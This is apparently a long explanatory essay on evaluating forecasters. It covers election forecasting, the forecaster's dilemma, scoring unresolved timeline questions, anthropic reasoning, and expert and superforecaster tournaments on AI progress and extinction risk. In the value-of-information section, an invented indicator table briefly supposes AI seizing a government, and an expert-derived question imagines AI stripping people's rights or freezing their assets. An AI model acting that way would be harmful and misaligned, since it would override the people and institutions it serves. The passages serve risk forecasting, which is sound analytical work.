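Grimmer and colleagues first compared a skilled forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. They assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit has none of the forecaster's information and that elections are independent of one another. These generous assumptions make each election as informative as possible. Grimmer and colleagues then calculated how many elections it would take to give the forecaster a 95% chance of calling more winners than the pundit.

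FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to show that they do better than a coin flip. A forecaster with 95% accuracy would need 24 years, and one with 55% accuracy would need 2,236 years.

Counting correct calls ignores the stated probabilities, so Grimmer and colleagues also compared Brier scores. They imagined elections in which the favorite always has an 89% chance of winning, as Joe Biden did in FiveThirtyEight's final forecast in 2020. A forecaster who always says 89% would need 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better score than someone who always says 50%. Against someone who always says 85%, it would take 2,588 years.

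To find out how much state results help, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulated 40,000 sequences of 1,000 elections, with realistic correlations between states. They then compared this perfect forecaster with four others, including The Economist's model and FiveThirtyEight's own outdated forecast from 2016. Using state-level Brier scores, they needed 56 to 88 years of elections to reliably distinguish the perfect forecaster from the others. Using errors in the predicted number of electoral votes, they needed at least 116 years and, in one case, more than 4,000. State results therefore help considerably, but they warn that the better forecaster of states may not be the better forecaster of the national winner, which depends mostly on swing states and large states.

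Real elections also change over time, so the true waits could be even longer. Early verdicts can mislead. In 2012, Nate Silver argued that forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth had a poor record. Forecasts based on polls did come closer to the popular vote in 2008 and 2012, but the average fundamentals forecast came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average errors were almost identical, at 1.0 percentage points for fundamentals and 0.9 for polls.

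Telling forecasters apart by outcomes takes longest when their forecasts are similar. When forecasts differ as sharply as FiveThirtyEight's and Sam Wang's did in 2016, even one election can be strong evidence. Many readers would also accept less certainty than Grimmer and colleagues require, particularly if they have to choose a forecast now.

Grimmer and colleagues doubt that judging the reasoning can make up for a lack of outcomes. They agree that theory and sound statistics can rule out implausible forecasts, but they think disputes between plausible ones are hard to settle without results. If they are right, it will often be too early to know which of two serious forecasters is better.

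### The forecaster's dilemma

All these calculations assume that nobody picked the questions because of how they turned out. In public debate, people often do, such as when they look back after a financial crisis or a flood to see who predicted it. In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a court later convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court cleared them in 2015.

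If people check forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma." Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 10% chance, a doomsayer gives each a 90% chance, and ten of them happen. On those ten, the calibrated forecaster has a Brier score of 0.81 and the doomsayer has 0.01, where lower is better. On all 100, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.09 and the doomsayer scores 0.73.

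Lerch and colleagues showed the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 random values. One forecaster knew everything predictable about each value. An "extremist" knew just as much but always added 2.5 to the forecast, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the values. Over all the values, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). But on the highest 5% of values, the extremist's error was lower (1.61 against 2.12).

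They also found the problem in real economic forecasts. They compared four models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model that scored best over the whole period did worse than a simple baseline on only the weakest 10% or so of quarters. Judged only on quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

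The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster did best even on the extreme values when enough of the variation was predictable. The arrival of advanced AI is hard to predict, so a person who becomes famous for one correct forecast about it may simply have made extreme forecasts.

### Grouping by what the forecaster predicted

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that the problem also arises outside disasters, such as when a supermarket forecasts the average sales of each product. A forecast can't be below zero, so every product that sold nothing that day had a forecast that was too high, even if the forecasts were perfect. Likewise, the best-selling products will mostly have sold more than predicted.

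Tichy's remedy is to group the products by their forecasts. Products with forecast sales of five should sell about five on average, although some will sell none and others ten. The same method works for probabilities. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 20% chance and another 100 events an 80% chance:

| Group | Number of events | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
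| Forecast of 20% | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast of 80% | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Events that happened | 100 | 68% | 100% |
| Events that didn't happen | 100 | 32% | 0% |

The first two rows show that the forecaster is calibrated. The last two rows contain the same 200 forecasts but seem to show a forecaster who underestimated everything that happened and overestimated everything that didn't. A critic who collects only failed warnings will therefore make a calibrated forecaster look alarmist, and one who collects only surprises will make the same forecaster look complacent.

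Grouping by forecast requires many forecasts. Tichy notes that narrow groups give a more detailed picture but contain fewer cases, so chance affects them more. Few people have published enough AI forecasts to fill even two or three groups, and many of those forecasts depend on the same developments.

People who care mainly about disasters may still want a score that emphasizes them. Lerch and colleagues tested weighted scoring rules that do this while remaining proper. These rules use every case, including those without a disaster, and in the simulation they restored the perfect forecaster's lead over the extremist. But they were generally little better than ordinary scores at telling good forecasts from bad ones, and sometimes worse, because rare disasters provide so few observations.

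## What does it show that a predicted event has not happened yet?

If a forecaster expects something within ten years, critics often start asking after two or three why it hasn't happened. The wait is evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures its strength. Every timeline forecast implies a survival probability for each date, which is one minus the probability that the event will have happened by then. If the event hasn't happened, the likelihood ratio between forecasters A and B is:

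A's survival probability ÷ B's survival probability

A ratio of 0.5 means that the wait has halved the odds that A is right rather than B.

### Two forecasters and one milestone

Forecaster A gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of year 1, 50% by year 2, 75% by year 4 and 95% by year 10. Forecaster B gives 2%, 5%, 12% and 35% for the same dates. The last column shows how a reader who started undecided between them should rate A if the milestone hasn't arrived by each date.

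| End of year | A's survival probability | B's survival probability | Ratio of A to B | Chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 4 | 25% | 88% | 0.28 | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 65% | 0.08 | 7% |

If the milestone arrives in year 2, the evidence is much stronger. A gave that year a 30% chance (50% minus 20%) and B gave it 3%, so arrival favors A by ten to one and raises the undecided reader's confidence in A from 50% to 91%. Evidence that strong for B would require most of the decade to pass without the milestone.

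Evidence against a forecast builds slowly while the predicted event has not happened. No rival can give non-arrival a probability above 100%, so non-arrival can favor a rival by at most one divided by the probability the forecast gave it. A gave a 50% chance that the milestone would not arrive within two years, so two years without it can favor a rival over A by at most two to one, even if the rival thought the milestone was impossible. Arrival can favor one forecast over another by any ratio. If the milestone arrived in year 2, to which A gave a 30% chance, the evidence would favor A by 300 to one over a rival who had given that year only a 0.1% chance.

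The test is fair to B despite this asymmetry. If B is right, there is a 95% chance that B will be ahead after two years by nearly two to one, and a 5% chance that A will be ahead by ten to one. But an early lead is weak evidence of which forecast is better, because even if A's forecast is exactly right, there is an 80% chance that B will be ahead at the end of year 1.

The milestone's arrival also supports A only if it comes early. Arrival in years 3 or 4 would favor A by only 3.6 to one. Arrival in years 5 to 10 would slightly favor B, who gave that period a 23% chance, compared with A's 20%. If the milestone arrives in year 8, A's supporters can't fairly cite its arrival as evidence that A forecast better than B.

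### Scoring a question that is still open

Statisticians who study how long patients survive or machines keep running often have to stop observing before the death or breakdown occurs. They call such data "right-censored". As *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) explains, we know only that the event hadn't happened up to a certain time.

The log score extends easily to this case. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) uses the forecast's probability density at the time of the event if someone observed it, and the survival probability if the question is still open. For forecasts divided into years, the probability of the year replaces the density. With higher scores being better:

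- if the event happened in year t, the score is ln(probability given to year t)
- if it hasn't happened by the end of year t, the score is ln(survival probability at the end of year t)

If the milestone has not arrived after two years, A scores ln 0.50 = −0.69 and B scores ln 0.95 = −0.05. If it arrives in year 2, A scores −1.20 and B scores −3.51.

Each new score for an open question replaces the last one, so adding A's score after year 1 to A's score after year 2 counts the first year twice.

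Scoring only the resolved questions would badly distort the comparison. Suppose there are 100 independent milestones like this one, and B's probabilities are correct. After two years, five milestones have arrived. A scores 2.30 points higher than B on each of those, and B scores 0.64 points higher than A on each of the 95 still open. A is ahead by 11.5 points if only the resolved questions count, even though B leads by about 49 points across all 100.

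*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this form of the log score is still proper and shows that several popular alternatives, including an integrated version of the Brier score, are not. But *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* finds an extension of the Brier score that is proper under certain conditions.

The proofs also need an assumption about when observation stops. Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, shows that a log score for several competing types of event is strictly proper if the censoring is "non-informative". Roughly, this means that the stopping time gives no further information about when the event would have happened. A grading date fixed in advance meets this condition, but a critic violates it if they hear that a company is about to announce the milestone and grade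 the forecast the day before.

### Quiet years and forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe usually give low probabilities over long periods, so years without one are even weaker evidence about their accuracy. One group of forecasters has put the risk by 2100 at 20%, and another at 0.12%. Suppose both forecasts date from 2022 and spread the risk evenly over the following 78 years. The risk in the first four years is then about 1% under the higher forecast and 0.006% under the lower one. Four years without a catastrophe multiply the odds favoring the higher forecast over the lower one by 0.990 ÷ 0.99994, a drop of about 1%.

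The answer changes if the higher forecast concentrates its risk in a few years:

| Timing of the 20% risk | Risk in the first four years | Effect of four quiet years on the odds | Risk left until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even until 2100 | 1% | 1% lower | 19% |
| Half in the first four years | 10% | 10% lower | 11% |
| All in the first four years | 20% | 20% lower | 0% |
| None in the first four years | 0% | Almost no change | 20% |

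The third forecaster has to give up the warning entirely because the dangerous period has passed, but the odds that the original 20% was sound have fallen by only a fifth. The same will be true of the other forecasters if nothing happens before 2100, because a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no catastrophe. A catastrophe, on the other hand, would favor 20% over 0.12% by 167 to one.

A forecast that the danger will begin only when AI reaches a certain level of ability belongs in the last row until AI reaches that level. Years without harm before then may count against the forecaster's timeline, but they hardly test the claim about danger. A much stronger test is whether harm occurs in the years after AI reaches that level.

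Skeptics often appeal to a longer record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things people expected to destroy civilization, notes that civilization is still here, and concludes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. This argument can be strong. If someone had used one method to give ten independent catastrophes a 20% chance each, and none had happened by its deadline, that outcome would be about nine times as likely under a rival's forecast of 0.12% each.

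To use the record this way, though, we need to know the probabilities and deadlines people gave, and many famous warnings had neither. People who worried about overpopulation may also have used different methods from people who now worry about AI, so the failure of the overpopulation predictions is only weak evidence against the AI ones.

### How people misjudge a long wait

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) tested whether people can do this kind of updating. In one problem, there is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it. As you open the drawers one by one without finding the letter, you have to estimate how likely it is to be in the desk at all and how likely it is to be in the next drawer.

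If the desk has n drawers and the initial chance that it contains the letter is L, then after i drawers turn out to be empty, that chance becomes L(n − i)/(n − iL). Dividing this by n − i, the number of unopened drawers, gives the chance that the letter is in the next drawer.

| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
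| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

As time passes without the event, the long-term chance that it will happen falls while the short-term chance rises. In one study, 61 students answered one long-term and one short-term question, about either a desk or an equivalent wait for a bus. Of these, 35 saw that the long-term chance falls, 27 saw that the short-term chance rises, and only 12 got both right. Nobody who had to give numbers got all three right.

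The most common mistake was to hold a probability constant. Some students left the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points for every empty one, so after seven empty drawers they gave the desk 10% when the answer is 33%. People could make both mistakes with AI forecasts, either by ignoring a long wait or by subtracting a fixed amount from the probability for each year without the predicted event.

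Students did better on a more concrete version of the problem. When Falk and colleagues described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 students solved it. But none of the 54 then solved the bus problem, which requires the same reasoning. A later group of 109 had a higher success rate on the desk problem, and again none of them solved the bus problem.

The short-term chance rises only if failed attempts eliminate possibilities. Falk and colleagues also describe a drunk man who keeps retrying the same keys because he can't remember which have failed. His chance of opening the door on the next try falls along with his confidence that he has the right bunch. AI research might resemble either search. If there are a few plausible routes to a milestone and researchers are eliminating them, the chance of reaching it in the next year can rise even as the chance of ever reaching it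 falls. If nobody knows how many routes there are, a long wait should lower estimates of the chance for the next year.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a simple model of the second kind in 2012, which is quoted in an editor's note to the online version of Falk and colleagues' chapter. The model treats each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years without it would have been only 0.3%. With a 1% chance each year, it would have been 57%. The wait is therefore strong evidence against the 10% rate, but it barely helps distinguish an expected delay of 200 years from one of two million. The model ignores everything else known about AI, including its progress.

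### Near misses

A year without a disaster may still include a near miss, an accident that almost became a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organizations fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data about failures but told only one group about a near miss. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate danger and take more risks when they interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this, since both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster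 near misses can produce sense of security*.

Recording a near miss only as "no disaster" can make someone slightly more confident that a technology is safe when they should be much more worried. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, a safe one has a 2% chance, and half of all incidents become disasters. The chance of a year without a disaster is 90% for the dangerous technology and 99% for the safe one, so such a year slightly favors safety. But the chance of a year with an incident that stops short of disaster is 10% for the dangerous technology and 1% for the safe one, so such a year favors danger by ten to one.

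A near miss can sometimes be reassuring. If everyone knew that incidents were common and disagreed only about whether safeguards would stop 95% of them or 50%, an incident that the safeguards stopped would favor the 95% estimate by 1.9 to one. The researchers make a related distinction on PreventionWeb between "vulnerable" near misses, which make a system seem fragile, and "resilient" ones, which make it seem robust. To tell which kind a near miss is, an investigator has to find out whether a safeguard or luck prevented the disaster.

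### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A predicted disaster may not happen because the warning led people to prevent it. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 20% chance if nobody acts and a 2% chance if a government adopts certain rules, while a skeptic gives it 0.12% in either case. If the government adopts the rules and nothing happens, the odds that the forecaster rather than the skeptic was right fall by only about 2%. If the government does not act and nothing happens, those odds fall by about 20%. Toxic pollution is therefore an awkward example for Palladium, since many governments passed laws to limit it.

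Skeptics can fairly reply that anyone whose warning doesn't come true can use this defense. It deserves credit only if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand and people took the action. Even then, the event's absence doesn't prove that the action worked, because skeptics expected the same result without it.

Places that ignored the warning provide a better test. If five comparable and independent countries didn't adopt the rules, and the forecaster gave each a 20% chance of disaster, the forecaster should have given only a 33% chance that all five would escape (0.8⁵). If they do escape, the evidence favors the skeptic by three to one. This test is hard to apply to a danger that one company or country could impose on the whole world.

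People also dismiss warnings that come too early. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes someone who cautions against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. Each dose proves safe, so the people taking the drug decide the warnings are fraudulent. They take 1,000 mg and die. Alexander concludes that if someone says an event might happen now because it will happen eventually, their prediction hasn't failed just because the event hasn't happened yet.

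That conclusion is slightly too generous, because a failed warning should count more against a forecaster the more confident it was. If the cautious person had given each dose a 5% chance of being fatal, three safe doses would lower the odds of their forecasts by 14% relative to those of someone who was sure the drug was harmless. If they had given each dose a 90% chance, the odds would fall by a factor of 1,000. Safe small doses also provide little evidence about a much larger one, just as safe AI systems provide limited evidence about far more capable ones.

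A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the argument obviously started from the wish to excuse failed predictions about AI danger and worked backward. This objection concerns motive and doesn't refute the example. But it is reasonable to worry that someone who never attaches probabilities to their warnings can use the same defense forever.

### Histories that nobody could survive to see

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that we therefore underestimate the risk of such disasters when we rely on the historical record. Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption and five have an eruption that humans survive. Only five of the 55 histories with survivors, or 9%, contain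 an eruption, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors typically see. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that nobody could survive.

Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural risks, but Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends the argument to failed prophecies. People can only notice that doomsday preachers were wrong in worlds that survived, so for all we know the preachers are good at predicting doomsday.

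Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this overlooks the fact that long survival is itself evidence of a low eruption rate. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

We can check this by extending the volcano example to eleven periods of a million years, in which survivors find traces of one eruption. Compare a true rate of 50% per period with a rate of one in 11:

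| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 50% | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Favors the lower rate by 281 to one |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | Favors the higher rate by 3.9 to one |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | Favors the lower rate by 72 to one |

The evidence as a whole supports a rate close to the one survivors observe. Someone who looks only at the second row will instead conclude that there is a great danger that the record doesn't show.

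The disagreement is about whether people may use their own survival as evidence when they couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people who are already 100, their survival is no evidence about the diet. It is strong evidence if the researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100. Thomas thinks humanity's position is more like the second case. A Martian who watched Earth from safety could certainly treat humanity's survival as evidence of low risk, and humans have essentially the same information. Thomas acknowledges that this relies on a contested view about how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance.

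*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reaches the same conclusion with the Cold War. It supposes that the Cold War was equally likely to have had a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. Humanity would survive 1% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second, so survival favors the second by 90 to one. The two best-known theories of how to reason about one's own existence, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, both give this answer. The post adds that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so if such wars were likely, most people living afterward would find evidence of past ones.

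*A Pin and a Balloon* still accepts that survivors underestimate natural risks, though it finds that Earth probably has at least millions of habitable years left. It mainly warns that a natural catastrophe may be overdue, in which case small human actions could set it off.

The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence has little practical effect on recent AI forecasts. Observers would survive most AI milestones, so they could see whether those milestones had happened. For a 20% forecast of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, four years without extinction lower the probability by about one percentage point if survival counts as evidence, and not at all if it doesn't.

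## Do early indicators show whose long-range forecast to trust?

Early indicators arrive much sooner than the events that long-range forecasts are about. It makes sense to trust the long-range forecasts of whoever predicted the indicators best if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions, or if rival long-range forecasts imply different probabilities for the indicators.

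### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, ranging from benchmark scores a few years away to human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved.

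Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities they gave to four results that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio favoring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
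| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how fast AI models improved, so the real figure is probably much lower.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters had expected less change in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

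Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

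FRI then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These accuracy scores are therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe the high or the low estimates of extinction risk.

A weak relationship could still exist. With 169 participants, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.15 to 0.15. Luck also makes any real relationship look weaker. If luck explains half of the variation in accuracy scores, a correlation of 0.20 between skill and beliefs about risk will appear as only 0.14. The 38 questions covered bioweapons and carbon capture as well as AI, so accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative.

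More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts put it at 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

### A year of AI forecasts

The website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 participants expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

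| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
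| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(The second figure in two of the rows includes OpenAI's model o3.)

The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but much too low on revenue. Many participants seem to have assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold. On Cybench, some didn't extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm people.

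Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison includes few serious skeptics, since 90% of participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

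### Why people can agree on benchmarks and disagree on AGI

A person might expect AGI to arrive late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much weight they give benchmark progress.

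Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance that AI will pass a coding benchmark this year. If it does, one puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60%, and the other puts it at 10%. AI then passes the benchmark. Both gave this result the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is one, and the result doesn't help us tell which of them is right about AGI. Both may become more confident that AGI is near, but they'll still disagree.

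A high score on RE-Bench might mean less than it seems to, because its seven tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks going on at once. In a survey described by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters would have changed their minds if AI could do month-long research tasks, but not because of high scores on RE-Bench.

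To test Lifland's view against Erdil's, we need an earlier event to which they assign different probabilities. Measures of AI's practical usefulness are more promising than benchmarks. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are a counterexample, because even this unusually bullish group of forecasters greatly underestimated them.

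### An expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

FRI also runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025, FRI asked them for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved. The experts' median forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

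AI solved two of the remaining six problems within 15 months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 while working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

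A quarter of the experts had given 3% or less for 2027, and a tenth had given 44.5% or more. If we count a published proof as a solution, the outcome favors any member of the higher group over any member of the lower one by at least about 15 to one.

But many of the people who gave low forecasts cited the prize rules, under which at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and an award. They thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, however good AI became. If the question requires an award, the Riemann proof can't count before November 2028. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. Someone who gave 3% because of the rules may therefore have forecast the official answer well without underestimating AI, and only their written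 reasoning can show this.

Other reasons for low forecasts look worse now. Some participants argued that large language models could never solve such problems and that AI would need entirely new architectures. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against that. One expert made the narrower claim that the AI of the time couldn't do this kind of creative mathematics, which may have been true in 2025.

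Many of the participants with high forecasts had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was on track to solve one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". They were right to expect a solution at about that time, but it came from a different company.

They had also argued that mathematics suits AI because people can verify the answers. If so, the proofs are weaker evidence about AGI, which would also have to do work that is much harder to check.

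### What the panel expects now

The panel has underestimated AI's near-term progress in other areas too. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

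The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR estimated a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

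In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' overall chance for 2050 is therefore only about 40%, which is the 80% chance that it happens at all multiplied by the 50% chance that it then happens by 2050.

FRI also asked 264 experts and superforecasters to repeat their forecast from nine months earlier of AI's impact on society by 2040. The scale put credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were modest. The panelists may have reacted too little to the surprises, or they may have thought that test scores are weak evidence of social impact.

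### How to choose a more informative indicator

The **value of information** of an indicator is how much someone expects to learn from it about the question they really care about. It depends on how likely the indicator is and how much each answer would change their mind. There are several versions, and one uses the Brier score. Let p be the current probability of a catastrophe, c the probability that the indicator occurs, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of a catastrophe if it does or doesn't occur. Then:

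value of information = c(p₁ − p)² + (1 − c)(p₀ − p)²

This is the expected improvement in the person's Brier score from learning about the indicator. Its maximum is p(1 − p), the expected improvement from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

Here are three invented indicators for someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance:

| Indicator | Chance it occurs | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Value of information | Share of maximum |
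|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a serious accident | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.0100 | 11% |
| AI briefly seizes a government | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.0006 | 0.7% |
| AI passes a benchmark | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.0002 | 0.25% |

The seizure of a government would change this person's mind the most, but it is so unlikely that they expect to learn little by watching for it. They already expect AI to pass the benchmark, so a pass would hardly change their mind.

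The risks in the last rows average 10%, as they must. People who expect an indicator to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports conditional forecasts from LEAP's recent surveys. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. But if slow and rapid progress were equally likely and the only possibilities, learning which had occurred would provide only about 3% of the maximum value of information, because a catastrophe would be unlikely in either case.

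In the latest survey, from June and July 2026, panelists expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat whether AI progressed slowly or rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. They did expect the speed of progress to make a large difference to health, forecasting 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress.

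Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn. An indicator can have a high value of information and still be useless for comparing two forecasters if both give it the same probability.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Some people look for indicators by taking a company's prediction and working out which milestones should come first. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues instead interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each which plausible events would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for resolution.

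Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their views. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative.

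The highest-scoring new question, at 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The next highest, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away many people's rights or access to services, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The highest-scoring platform question, whether researchers would succeed in aligning superintelligent AI, scored only 0.28%.

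The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because platform users often choose questions they find interesting, not because the answers would help predict extinction. There were also only eight raters, all relatively skeptical about AI risk, and they had to estimate low probabilities very quickly. More worried experts tended to value questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI, so a different panel might have ranked the questions differently.

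### Two groups that hardly moved

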